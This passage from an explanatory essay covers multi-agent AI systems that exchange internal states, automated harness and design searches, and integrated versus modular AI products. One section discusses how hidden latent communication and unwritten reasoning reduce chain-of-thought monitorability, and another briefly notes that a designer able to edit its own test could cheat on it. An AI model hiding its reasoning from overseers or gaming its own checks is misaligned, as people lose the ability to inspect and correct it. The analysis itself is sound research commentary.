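The matrix comes from the model's input and output layers, so the method requires no training. In the simplest version of the experiment, each team had a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver, all copies of one model.

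The paper's headline gain of 14.6% compares LatentMAS with a single model, and most of that gain comes from using a team at all. The fairer comparison is with the same team communicating in text. Over that baseline, LatentMAS gained an average of 2.8% for teams that worked in sequence and 4.6% for teams of specialists who reported to a summarizer.

Zou and colleagues report 24 comparisons between LatentMAS and text communication for teams of Qwen3 models working in sequence. LatentMAS scored higher in 18, tied in two and scored lower in four, with an average lead of about 1.5 percentage points. Some of the larger differences are on mathematics contests with only 30 questions, where one extra correct answer adds 3.3 points. Zou and colleagues also tuned LatentMAS's settings, which may have helped it slightly.

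The savings are much larger and more consistent. LatentMAS produced 71% fewer output tokens than text for teams working in sequence and 84% fewer for teams of specialists, and it ran about four times as fast in both cases. The token count leaves out the internal steps, which also take computing time, but the running times include them. These are the results for a set of graduate-level science questions, using the 14-billion-parameter model and teams working in sequence:

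| Design | Accuracy | Output tokens | Running time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 48.5% | 5,547 | 1,043 |
| Team using text | 51.5% | 12,676 | 9,714 |
| Team using internal states | 52.0% | 5,454 | 1,475 |

Zou and colleagues argue that, under certain assumptions, a single internal step could express as much information as several hundred tokens. The small gain in accuracy suggests that communicating through text had lost little information that mattered for these questions, and that its main drawback was slowness.

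LatentMAS passes caches between copies of the same model, whereas an ecosystem of separately built services would contain different models. Fu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Cache-to-Cache*, studied passing caches between different models. They first checked whether a cache can hold useful information that the words don't. They gave a model some worked examples followed by a question, then deleted the examples' part of the cache. This left only the cache for the question, which the model had processed with the examples in view. Its accuracy was 62.3%, compared with 58.4% without the examples and 63.4% when it kept them, so the question's cache held most of the benefit of the examples.

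Their method has one model share its understanding with another. Both models read the question, and a small network, which Fu and colleagues call a fuser, combines their caches. For each layer *n* of the receiving model, the new cache is

*C*<sub>*n*</sub> + *F*<sub>*n*</sub>(*C*<sub>*n*</sub>, *S*<sub>*n*</sub>),

where *C*<sub>*n*</sub> is the receiver's own cache, *S*<sub>*n*</sub> is the cache from the matching layer of the other model, and *F*<sub>*n*</sub> is the fuser's contribution. A gate on each layer can switch the contribution off, because some layers do better without it. The receiver then writes the answer. Fu and colleagues trained the fuser on 500,000 general examples and left both models unchanged.

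When the models exchanged caches, average accuracy was about 3% to 5% higher than when the first model wrote its analysis in text, and the system ran 2.5 times as fast. In one pair of small models, exchanging text took 1,596 milliseconds per question, including 1,312 for the first model to write its message. Exchanging caches took 445 milliseconds.

The speed comparison is convincing, but the accuracy comparison is less so. Fu and colleagues trained the fuser, but the models that exchanged text had no training in writing for each other. A fairer test would give those models similar training. The tests also used multiple-choice questions, which need much less communication than a long project does.

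Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of exchange could change their results, since their teams lost so much effort to written messages. It would probably help most where teams already do fairly well but use too many resources. It would not fix the crafting team's problem, which was dividing up a job that one agent could do in three steps.

Fu and colleagues also needed the internal states of both models, which companies that sell access to their models over the Internet normally keep private. Models from different companies may therefore still communicate through text after models within the same company have stopped doing so.

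### What people can no longer read

Exchanging internal states causes the loss of transparency that worried Shah. In LatentMAS, the first three agents write no text, so if the solver gives a strange answer, nobody can read their messages to find the error. With Fu and colleagues' method, people can read the receiver's answer but not what the other model contributed to it.

Zou and colleagues offer a partial remedy, a "debug mode" that converts an agent's internal steps into text. It should help developers find ordinary mistakes. To rely on it for safety, developers would also have to establish that the text leaves out nothing important, which is much harder.

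The gain and the loss also fall to different people. A developer might not give up readable messages for one or two points of accuracy, but a system that runs four times as fast is much cheaper to operate. If developers do drop text, cost will probably be the main reason, and the figures for speed and tokens don't measure the loss of oversight.

But keeping the text does not guarantee that people can follow the reasoning. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and that other methods of oversight can't yet fully replace reading that reasoning. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found that the ability to reason without writing the steps down closely tracks improvements in pretraining,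 the initial training on large amounts of data before developers adapt the model.

The readable part of a divided system may shrink even if its interfaces stay the same. A service could do most of its reasoning internally and send only a short, accurate conclusion. That message would still usefully limit what the next service receives, but it would reveal little about how the first service reached the conclusion.

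AgentFlow suggests that developers don't always have to choose between performance and readability. Its planner improved by 17 percentage points while the modules kept using a shared, explicit record. This gain is far larger than either method of exchanging internal states achieved over text, although the experiments used different tasks and can't be compared directly. Developers who want the benefits of integration could therefore first train the parts on the success of the whole system, and give up readable links only if doing so would still bring a large advantage.

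### The moving frontier

If integrated systems take over simpler tasks first, as Shah predicted, they seem close to taking over speech translation. The integrated model is slightly ahead of the chains when their language models are similar, but only after extra training, and the chains are still more reliable across the whole range of tests.

Shah and Drexler agreed that structured systems should cope better with unfamiliar conditions, but the integrated models coped better with noise and with speakers who mixed languages. Chains of separate models did better on long recordings. Which design is more robust seems to depend on whether the difficulty damages the information passed between models.

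The experiments with agents suggest that the frontier also depends on more than difficulty. Financial analysis and crafting were about equally complex by Kim and colleagues' measure, but a team of agents did much better than a single agent on financial analysis and much worse on crafting. If that is typical, integrated systems will do better early on tasks whose steps depend closely on each other, and separate agents may keep their advantage on large jobs that split into independent parts.

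A direct test of Shah's prediction would compare the same two designs on the same task as the models and budgets grew. Kim and colleagues provide limited evidence of this kind. The weaker of two Gemini models did best in teams of seven, while debating teams of the stronger model did best at a smaller size. This difference is in the direction Shah predicted, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

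For now, a company that sells a speech translation chain loses at most a point or two on clean speech, avoids the cost of training an integrated model, and can replace its recognizer whenever a better one appears. Keeping the chain is therefore not yet a sign that the company has missed a system-level redesign.

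## Who redesigns whole AI systems in practice

A company that sells a speech translation chain can keep it for now, but someone has to notice when it needs to be replaced. Drexler expected AI services that develop other services to do some of this work. Researchers have built early versions since 2024, and their experiments show which parts of a system an automated designer can change and which it tends to leave alone.

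### Automated search for better designs

Hu, Lu and Clune (2024), in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, had one language model write programs that call another. Their loop has four steps:

1. The archive starts with a few well-known designs, such as one in which several copies of a model debate an answer.
2. The designing model reads the archive, describes a new idea and writes it as a program. It then checks twice whether the idea is really new.
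3. The system tests the program on sample tasks. If the program crashes, the designing model gets up to five chances to repair it.
4. The program and its score go into the archive, and the loop repeats.

With GPT-4 as the designer and the weaker GPT-3.5 answering the questions, the best program for school mathematics got 53.4% right after 30 rounds, compared with 39.0% for the best hand-made design. On graduate-level science the gain was only 3 points, within the margin of error.

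The archive keeps programs that scored badly, whereas the two fan companies threw away any new part that made the fan worse. Keeping those programs could matter a great deal for architectural innovation. Hu and colleagues report that their best program for a set of visual puzzles combined ideas from rounds 5, 11 and 12 that had not scored highly at first.

El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025), in *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, tested whether the archive generally helps in this way. Programs averaged 52.2% on four benchmarks when the designer saw all its earlier work, and 55.9% when it saw only the original hand-made designs. The archive therefore seems to have hurt performance overall, and much of the loop's benefit may come from simply trying many times. However, they ran each version only three times, and the results varied a lot between runs.

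El and colleagues also asked when the search pays for itself. Suppose it costs *C*, and the new design then costs *d* per question and answers a fraction *a* correctly. The old design costs *d*₀ and answers *a*₀ correctly. After *n* questions, the new design gives cheaper correct answers if

(*C* + *nd*)/(*na*) < *d*₀/*a*₀.

If *d*/*a* is at least as large as *d*₀/*a*₀, the search never breaks even, however many questions it is used for. It broke even at about 15,000 questions on two of the benchmarks and never on the other two.

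### The searches of 2026

By 2026 most of these searches targeted the harness, the program that surrounds a language model and writes its prompts, runs its tools, stores its memory and determines when it stops. Many of the links between an AI agent's components are in its harness, so a search that can rewrite the whole harness can change the agent's architecture.

Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Harness*, gave a coding agent the code, scores and full logs of every earlier attempt. A typical run tested about 60 harnesses in a few hours. On new test questions in text classification, the best one scored 48.6%, against 40.9% for the best hand-made harness, and added less than a quarter as much text to the model's input. A harness for mathematics raised accuracy on 200 unseen olympiad-level problems by an average of 4.7 points across five models, four of which were not used in the search.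 However, an ordinary keyword search for similar solved problems raised accuracy by 3.4 points.

In *ADIAS*, Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2026) kept a running list of unsolved faults and had the designer work through it. After ten rounds, their agents scored on average 25.2% higher than those of the strongest rival method on five interactive benchmarks, again on held-out tasks.

A search like this makes many attempts, and more attempts can raise the success rate even if the harness stays the same. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026), Wang, Zhu and colleagues therefore compared one search method with plain repetition at the same budget. On command-line tasks, a single attempt with the starting harness succeeded 68.2% of the time. Five attempts, with the model picking the one it judged best, reached 72.3%, while the harness search reached only 67.4%. When they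 searched on one set of tasks and tested on another, the average was 63.2% both before and after the search. That test had only 34 tasks, so it could easily have missed a small gain.

Revising the harness helped much more on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to discover. The agent could revise its harness while playing, and its score rose from 43.3 to 77.5 with Claude Opus 4.8 and from 21.1 to 38.2 with GPT-5.6 Terra. The agents wrote themselves tools, including one that compares successive frames of a game. Wang and colleagues suggest that there was little to gain from a better harness in the first experiment because a basic command line is already enough for most of its tasks. Each new harness in the games was for a single game, so the experiment didn't test whether the harnesses would transfer.

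The number of tokens used in a search also varies widely. *HarnessX* (2026) reports a run that used 143.7 million tokens to look for one harness for a mixed set of assistant tasks and gained nothing. A second run kept separate harnesses for different groups of tasks, used 107.8 million tokens and gained 13.6 points. It also saved about 83,000 tokens per task, so the savings would equal the tokens used in the search after about 1,300 tasks. These gains are probably overstated, because the team measured them on the same tasks it used for the search.

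### What the searches can change

Each of these searches leaves some part of the system alone:

| Search | Can rewrite | Has to leave alone |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | The program that calls the model | The model |
| Lee and colleagues | The whole harness | The model |
| Jiang and colleagues | The whole harness, up to three components per revision | The model |
| *HarnessX* | Components attached at eight fixed points | The type of data at each point and, in most experiments, the model |

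These changes affect the links, but only those outside the model. A search of this kind could find that an agent should check its work before it answers, but not that the agent would do better with a model trained to work that way.

Several groups went further in the second half of 2026 and trained the model as well. Chen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *CoHARL*, trained an open model to repair software while a stronger model kept revising its harness. As with the fan's two new parts, the last column gives what the changes add together beyond the sum of their separate effects:

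| Benchmark | Start | Better harness only | Training only | Both | Both, beyond the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-rebench | 17.3% | +3.9 | +3.0 | +10.3 | +3.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 44.2% | +7.8 | +5.6 | +15.6 | +2.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 26.6% | +7.1 | +7.6 | +10.2 | −4.5 |

Making both changes together gave the best result on every benchmark, but the evidence that the changes depend on each other is weak. The extra 3.4 points on the first benchmark amount to fewer than four of its 110 tasks. On the third, the combined gain was smaller than the sum of the separate gains, and the training-only figure comes from another team's experiment.

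Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) give a clearer example in *WHALE*. They alternated between training small models and searching for a better harness. In mathematics, harness search alone achieved almost nothing, but the same search began to work after a small amount of training. A team responsible only for the harness would have found that its ideas didn't help and reasonably given up. Alternating in small steps also beat doing all the training first, by 9.2 points in mathematics and 5.3 in answering questions with a search tool.

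Other runs had no such dependence. *CoTrace* (2026) describes one run in which harness changes accounted for all nine newly solved tasks, and another in which the system rejected every harness change and training raised the number of solved tasks from 67 to 79. *JoMoHa* (2026) trained the harness designer together with the model that does the tasks, and reports the highest scores of the group. The pair reached 97.0%, compared with 89.5% when only the task model learned and 80.5% when only the designer did.

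Even these systems have fixed interfaces. Chen and colleagues did not let the designer change the training program or the general format in which the model issues commands. Such rules make sense because a designer that can edit its own test can cheat on it. But someone still has to decide where the fixed boundaries go, and so far people have done that.

### Familiar solutions

An automated designer might also have an information filter. Psychologists use the word fixation for people's tendency to stay with a familiar approach when a better one is available. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that language models should be prone to it too, because they build each word on the ones before. Measurements are more useful than this argument by analogy.

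In *When AI Designs AI*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected 327 human methods for six machine learning tasks and broke them down into modules, such as data preparation. They then gave each task to six coding agents, with and without the human papers and code, for a total of 72 combinations. They measured the distance between two methods as the number of modules that differed.

Of the agents' methods, 96.8% fit the module structure drawn from human work. Nearly half matched an existing human method exactly, and more than 70% differed from the nearest one in at most one module. The agents thus behaved much like the established firms in Henderson and Clark's theory, occasionally changing a part but almost never changing how the parts were arranged.

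The comparison lacks a human baseline. The human methods necessarily fit the structure, because Yang and colleagues built it from them. Most new human papers would probably also differ from an earlier one in only a module or two. The familiar designs were sometimes good enough. On classifying emotions in text, for example, eight of the 12 combinations beat the best human result.

Fixation is a more plausible explanation for the agents' poor results on a forecasting task, where the best agent's error was 35% higher than the best human method's. Giving the agents papers and code did not improve the best result, even though they could also use the Internet. But each agent had only 24 hours on one older graphics processor and at most ten attempts, so some may have seen the better method and failed to make it work.

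*ABSTRAL* (2026), which describes an automated designer for teams of agents, also reports that language models repeat the same structure under new names. To prevent this, it requires each new design to differ from earlier ones by a minimum number of changes in who communicates with whom. Asking for originality helps less. In *IDEAFix* (2026), prompts that called for wild or absurd ideas made models' suggestions somewhat more novel, but the models still converged on familiar ones.

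*HarnessX* provides the clearest case of a habit that did damage. During a search on customer-service tasks for a telephone company, the designer added another reminder to the agent's instructions five rounds in a row. The score rose from 89.5% to 100%, then slipped to 94.7% as the reminders began to conflict. The reviewing step noted that all five edits were of the same kind but approved a sixth anyway, and the score fell to 80.7%. This habit is very close to what Henderson and Clark meant by a problem-solving strategy.

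But the search recovered within two rounds by replacing the accumulated reminders with a structural change. Kasper's engineers, by contrast, kept blaming their customers' processing for years. An automated designer gets a new score every round and can see in the logs what went wrong.

Lee and colleagues' designer did better when it could read the full logs. Its typical harness reached 50.0% with them, compared with 34.9% when it had only scores and written summaries. A summary is an information filter, because whoever writes it has to decide in advance what is important. An AI company can remove this filter by changing a setting, as long as it can pay for the extra reading.

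### Integrated products and assembled ones

Companies that train models also sell products whose model and tools they develop together. OpenAI's deep research, which searches the web for many minutes and writes a report, is an early example. OpenAI launched it in February 2025 and said it had trained the underlying model by reinforcement learning on tasks that required a browser and a programming tool. Google had launched a product with the same name two months earlier.

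Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts open models, responded almost at once, giving itself 24 hours to build an open version around a model it had not trained. Its version answered about 55% of the questions on GAIA, a benchmark of assistant tasks, compared with the 67% that OpenAI had reported. Hugging Face recognized that the product was new and understood the workflow well enough to rebuild most of it in a day, but it could not reproduce the training. That may explain the remaining gap, although OpenAI was also using a newer model.

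Although the laboratories know their own models best, outside groups have built harnesses that outperform a laboratory's own on at least one benchmark. Wang and colleagues describe Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex command-line tool as products designed together with their makers' models. In the rankings that Lee and colleagues reproduce for one command-line benchmark, Claude Code solved 58.0% of tasks with Claude Opus 4.6, while nine harnesses from other groups solved between 62.9% and 81.8% with the same model. The comparison is a little unfair, because several of those groups had tuned their harnesses for this benchmark and Claude Code is a general product. Still, outsiders clearly can learn how a model and its tools affect each other just by running the model and reading what it does.

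Anthropic has also moved some of the redesign into Claude Code. According to *HarnessX*, a feature called Dynamic Workflows lets the model write a new harness script for its current task. The script lasts only for that session, so Claude Code doesn't build up better designs over time as the searches do.

Business writers have debated whether integrated or modular companies should win in AI. Stratechery's 2024 article *AI Integration and Modularization* starts from Clayton Christensen's view that integrated companies lead while a product is not yet good enough, because standard interfaces limit engineers' freedom to improve it. Google was then the most integrated company, with its own chips, models, cloud and applications. Amazon's cloud business was the least integrated and let customers choose among many companies' models. Stratechery expected models to become interchangeable, like processors,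 with most of the value going to companies that built on top of them.

Its account of Microsoft is more useful here than the forecast. Microsoft had optimized its systems around OpenAI's models, down to the chips. After OpenAI nearly collapsed in November 2023, Microsoft began to make its products less dependent on any one model. Microsoft's chief executive had described the benefits of integration to investors a month before the crisis, and the company gave some of them up because it did not control its partner. An observer who saw only the looser design might wrongly conclude that Microsoft had missed those benefits.

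### Shared protocols and interchangeable models

Assembled products need agreed interfaces. The best known is the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic published in November 2024 and OpenAI adopted in March 2025. A tool's maker lists what the tool can do and what inputs it needs. Any application that follows the protocol can then let its model call the tool. As with the common standard for chip-making equipment, a supplier can improve its part without asking anyone else.

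The protocol carries requests and results but not a model's internal states, and it gives the tool's maker no way to adjust the model when the model and the tool work badly together. For example, a search company could learn from its logs that models phrase their queries poorly. It could rewrite the tool's description or accept clumsier queries, but retraining the model might work better.

Swapping one model for another in such a system is modular innovation, and it often works. When Hu and colleagues moved their three puzzle-solving programs from GPT-3.5 to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, accuracy rose from about 13% to between 39% and 48%. But the program that had been best with GPT-3.5, which used an elaborate system of feedback, came last of the three with Claude Sonnet, and a simpler program came first. The elaborate program also did slightly worse than a simple hand-made design.

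A developer who only swapped the model would have seen a large improvement and might well have stopped there, 10 points short of what the new model could do. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) calls this a mismatch between brain and body, and warns that a model's abilities and its harness's demands can drift apart whenever either one changes. This is probably the most common way for builders of AI services to miss a better architecture, since every swap looks like a success. Rerunning a search after each new model would catch the mismatch.

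### Prime Video's merger

Redesign doesn't always need a search or a rival. Amazon's Prime Video had a tool that checked video streams for faults such as frozen pictures or out-of-sync sound. Its engineers built it from separate cloud services. One split each stream into frames and stored them, others fetched the frames and looked for faults, and another directed the work. In 2023 Marcin Kolny, one of the engineers, wrote in a company blog post that the tool had hit a hard limit at about 5% of the expected load. Directing the work and passing frames between services cost the most.

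The team moved everything into a single program, so that frames passed through the computer's own memory. The fault detectors stayed much the same, and the team could reuse a lot of its code. Running costs fell by more than 90%. This is close to a pure architectural innovation, and it was made by the same people who had built the old design.

Their case was easy because one team owned all the parts and no other business depended on keeping them separate. The fault was also obvious, since the tool stopped scaling and the team could see from the bill where the money went. If the separate services had been only somewhat worse than a single program, and cheap enough to run, the team might have kept them for years.

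### Access to the model

Aligner makers had to design, build and ship a machine before they learned whether its parts worked together, and each attempt took years. An AI developer can test dozens of harnesses in an afternoon and keep the old one if none is better. An organization that can test new architectures this quickly doesn't have to be very good at predicting which one will work.

This applies only to the parts a developer can change, and developers differ greatly in that respect:

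| Developer | Harness and tools | Training the model | Model's internal states |
|---|---|---|---|
| A laboratory, with its own model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A company that rents a closed model | Yes | Only as far as the laboratory allows | No |
| A company with an open model | Yes | Yes, if it can pay for computing | Yes |

In the joint experiments, Chen and colleagues, Kim and colleagues and the *HarnessX* team all trained open Qwen models with between 2 and 35 billion parameters. Chen's group and the *HarnessX* team used versions of Claude Opus as the designer, but they could only rent access to it. The researchers could look for the best combination of harness and model for a small system, but they had to use the strongest available model as it was.

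*HarnessX* lists as a limitation that training a model and its harness together requires control over both, while in practice different teams or organizations often control them. In its own experiments, training both gained a fairly modest 4.7 points over harness search alone. If that is typical, a company that rents its model can still get most of what it could gain from a redesign. If the pattern in Kim's mathematics experiment is more typical, some of the best harnesses will look useless to anyone who can't also train the model.

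The laboratories can change every part of the system, but they don't see most of the work that other companies do with their models, or the private data those companies hold. A hospital's software supplier may know exactly where a model and a records system work badly together. To fix this inside the model, the supplier would have to persuade a laboratory to train on its cases, and convince it that the gain was worth more than the next general improvement. With an open model, the supplier can try the fix itself, if it can afford the computing and is willing to start from a weaker model.
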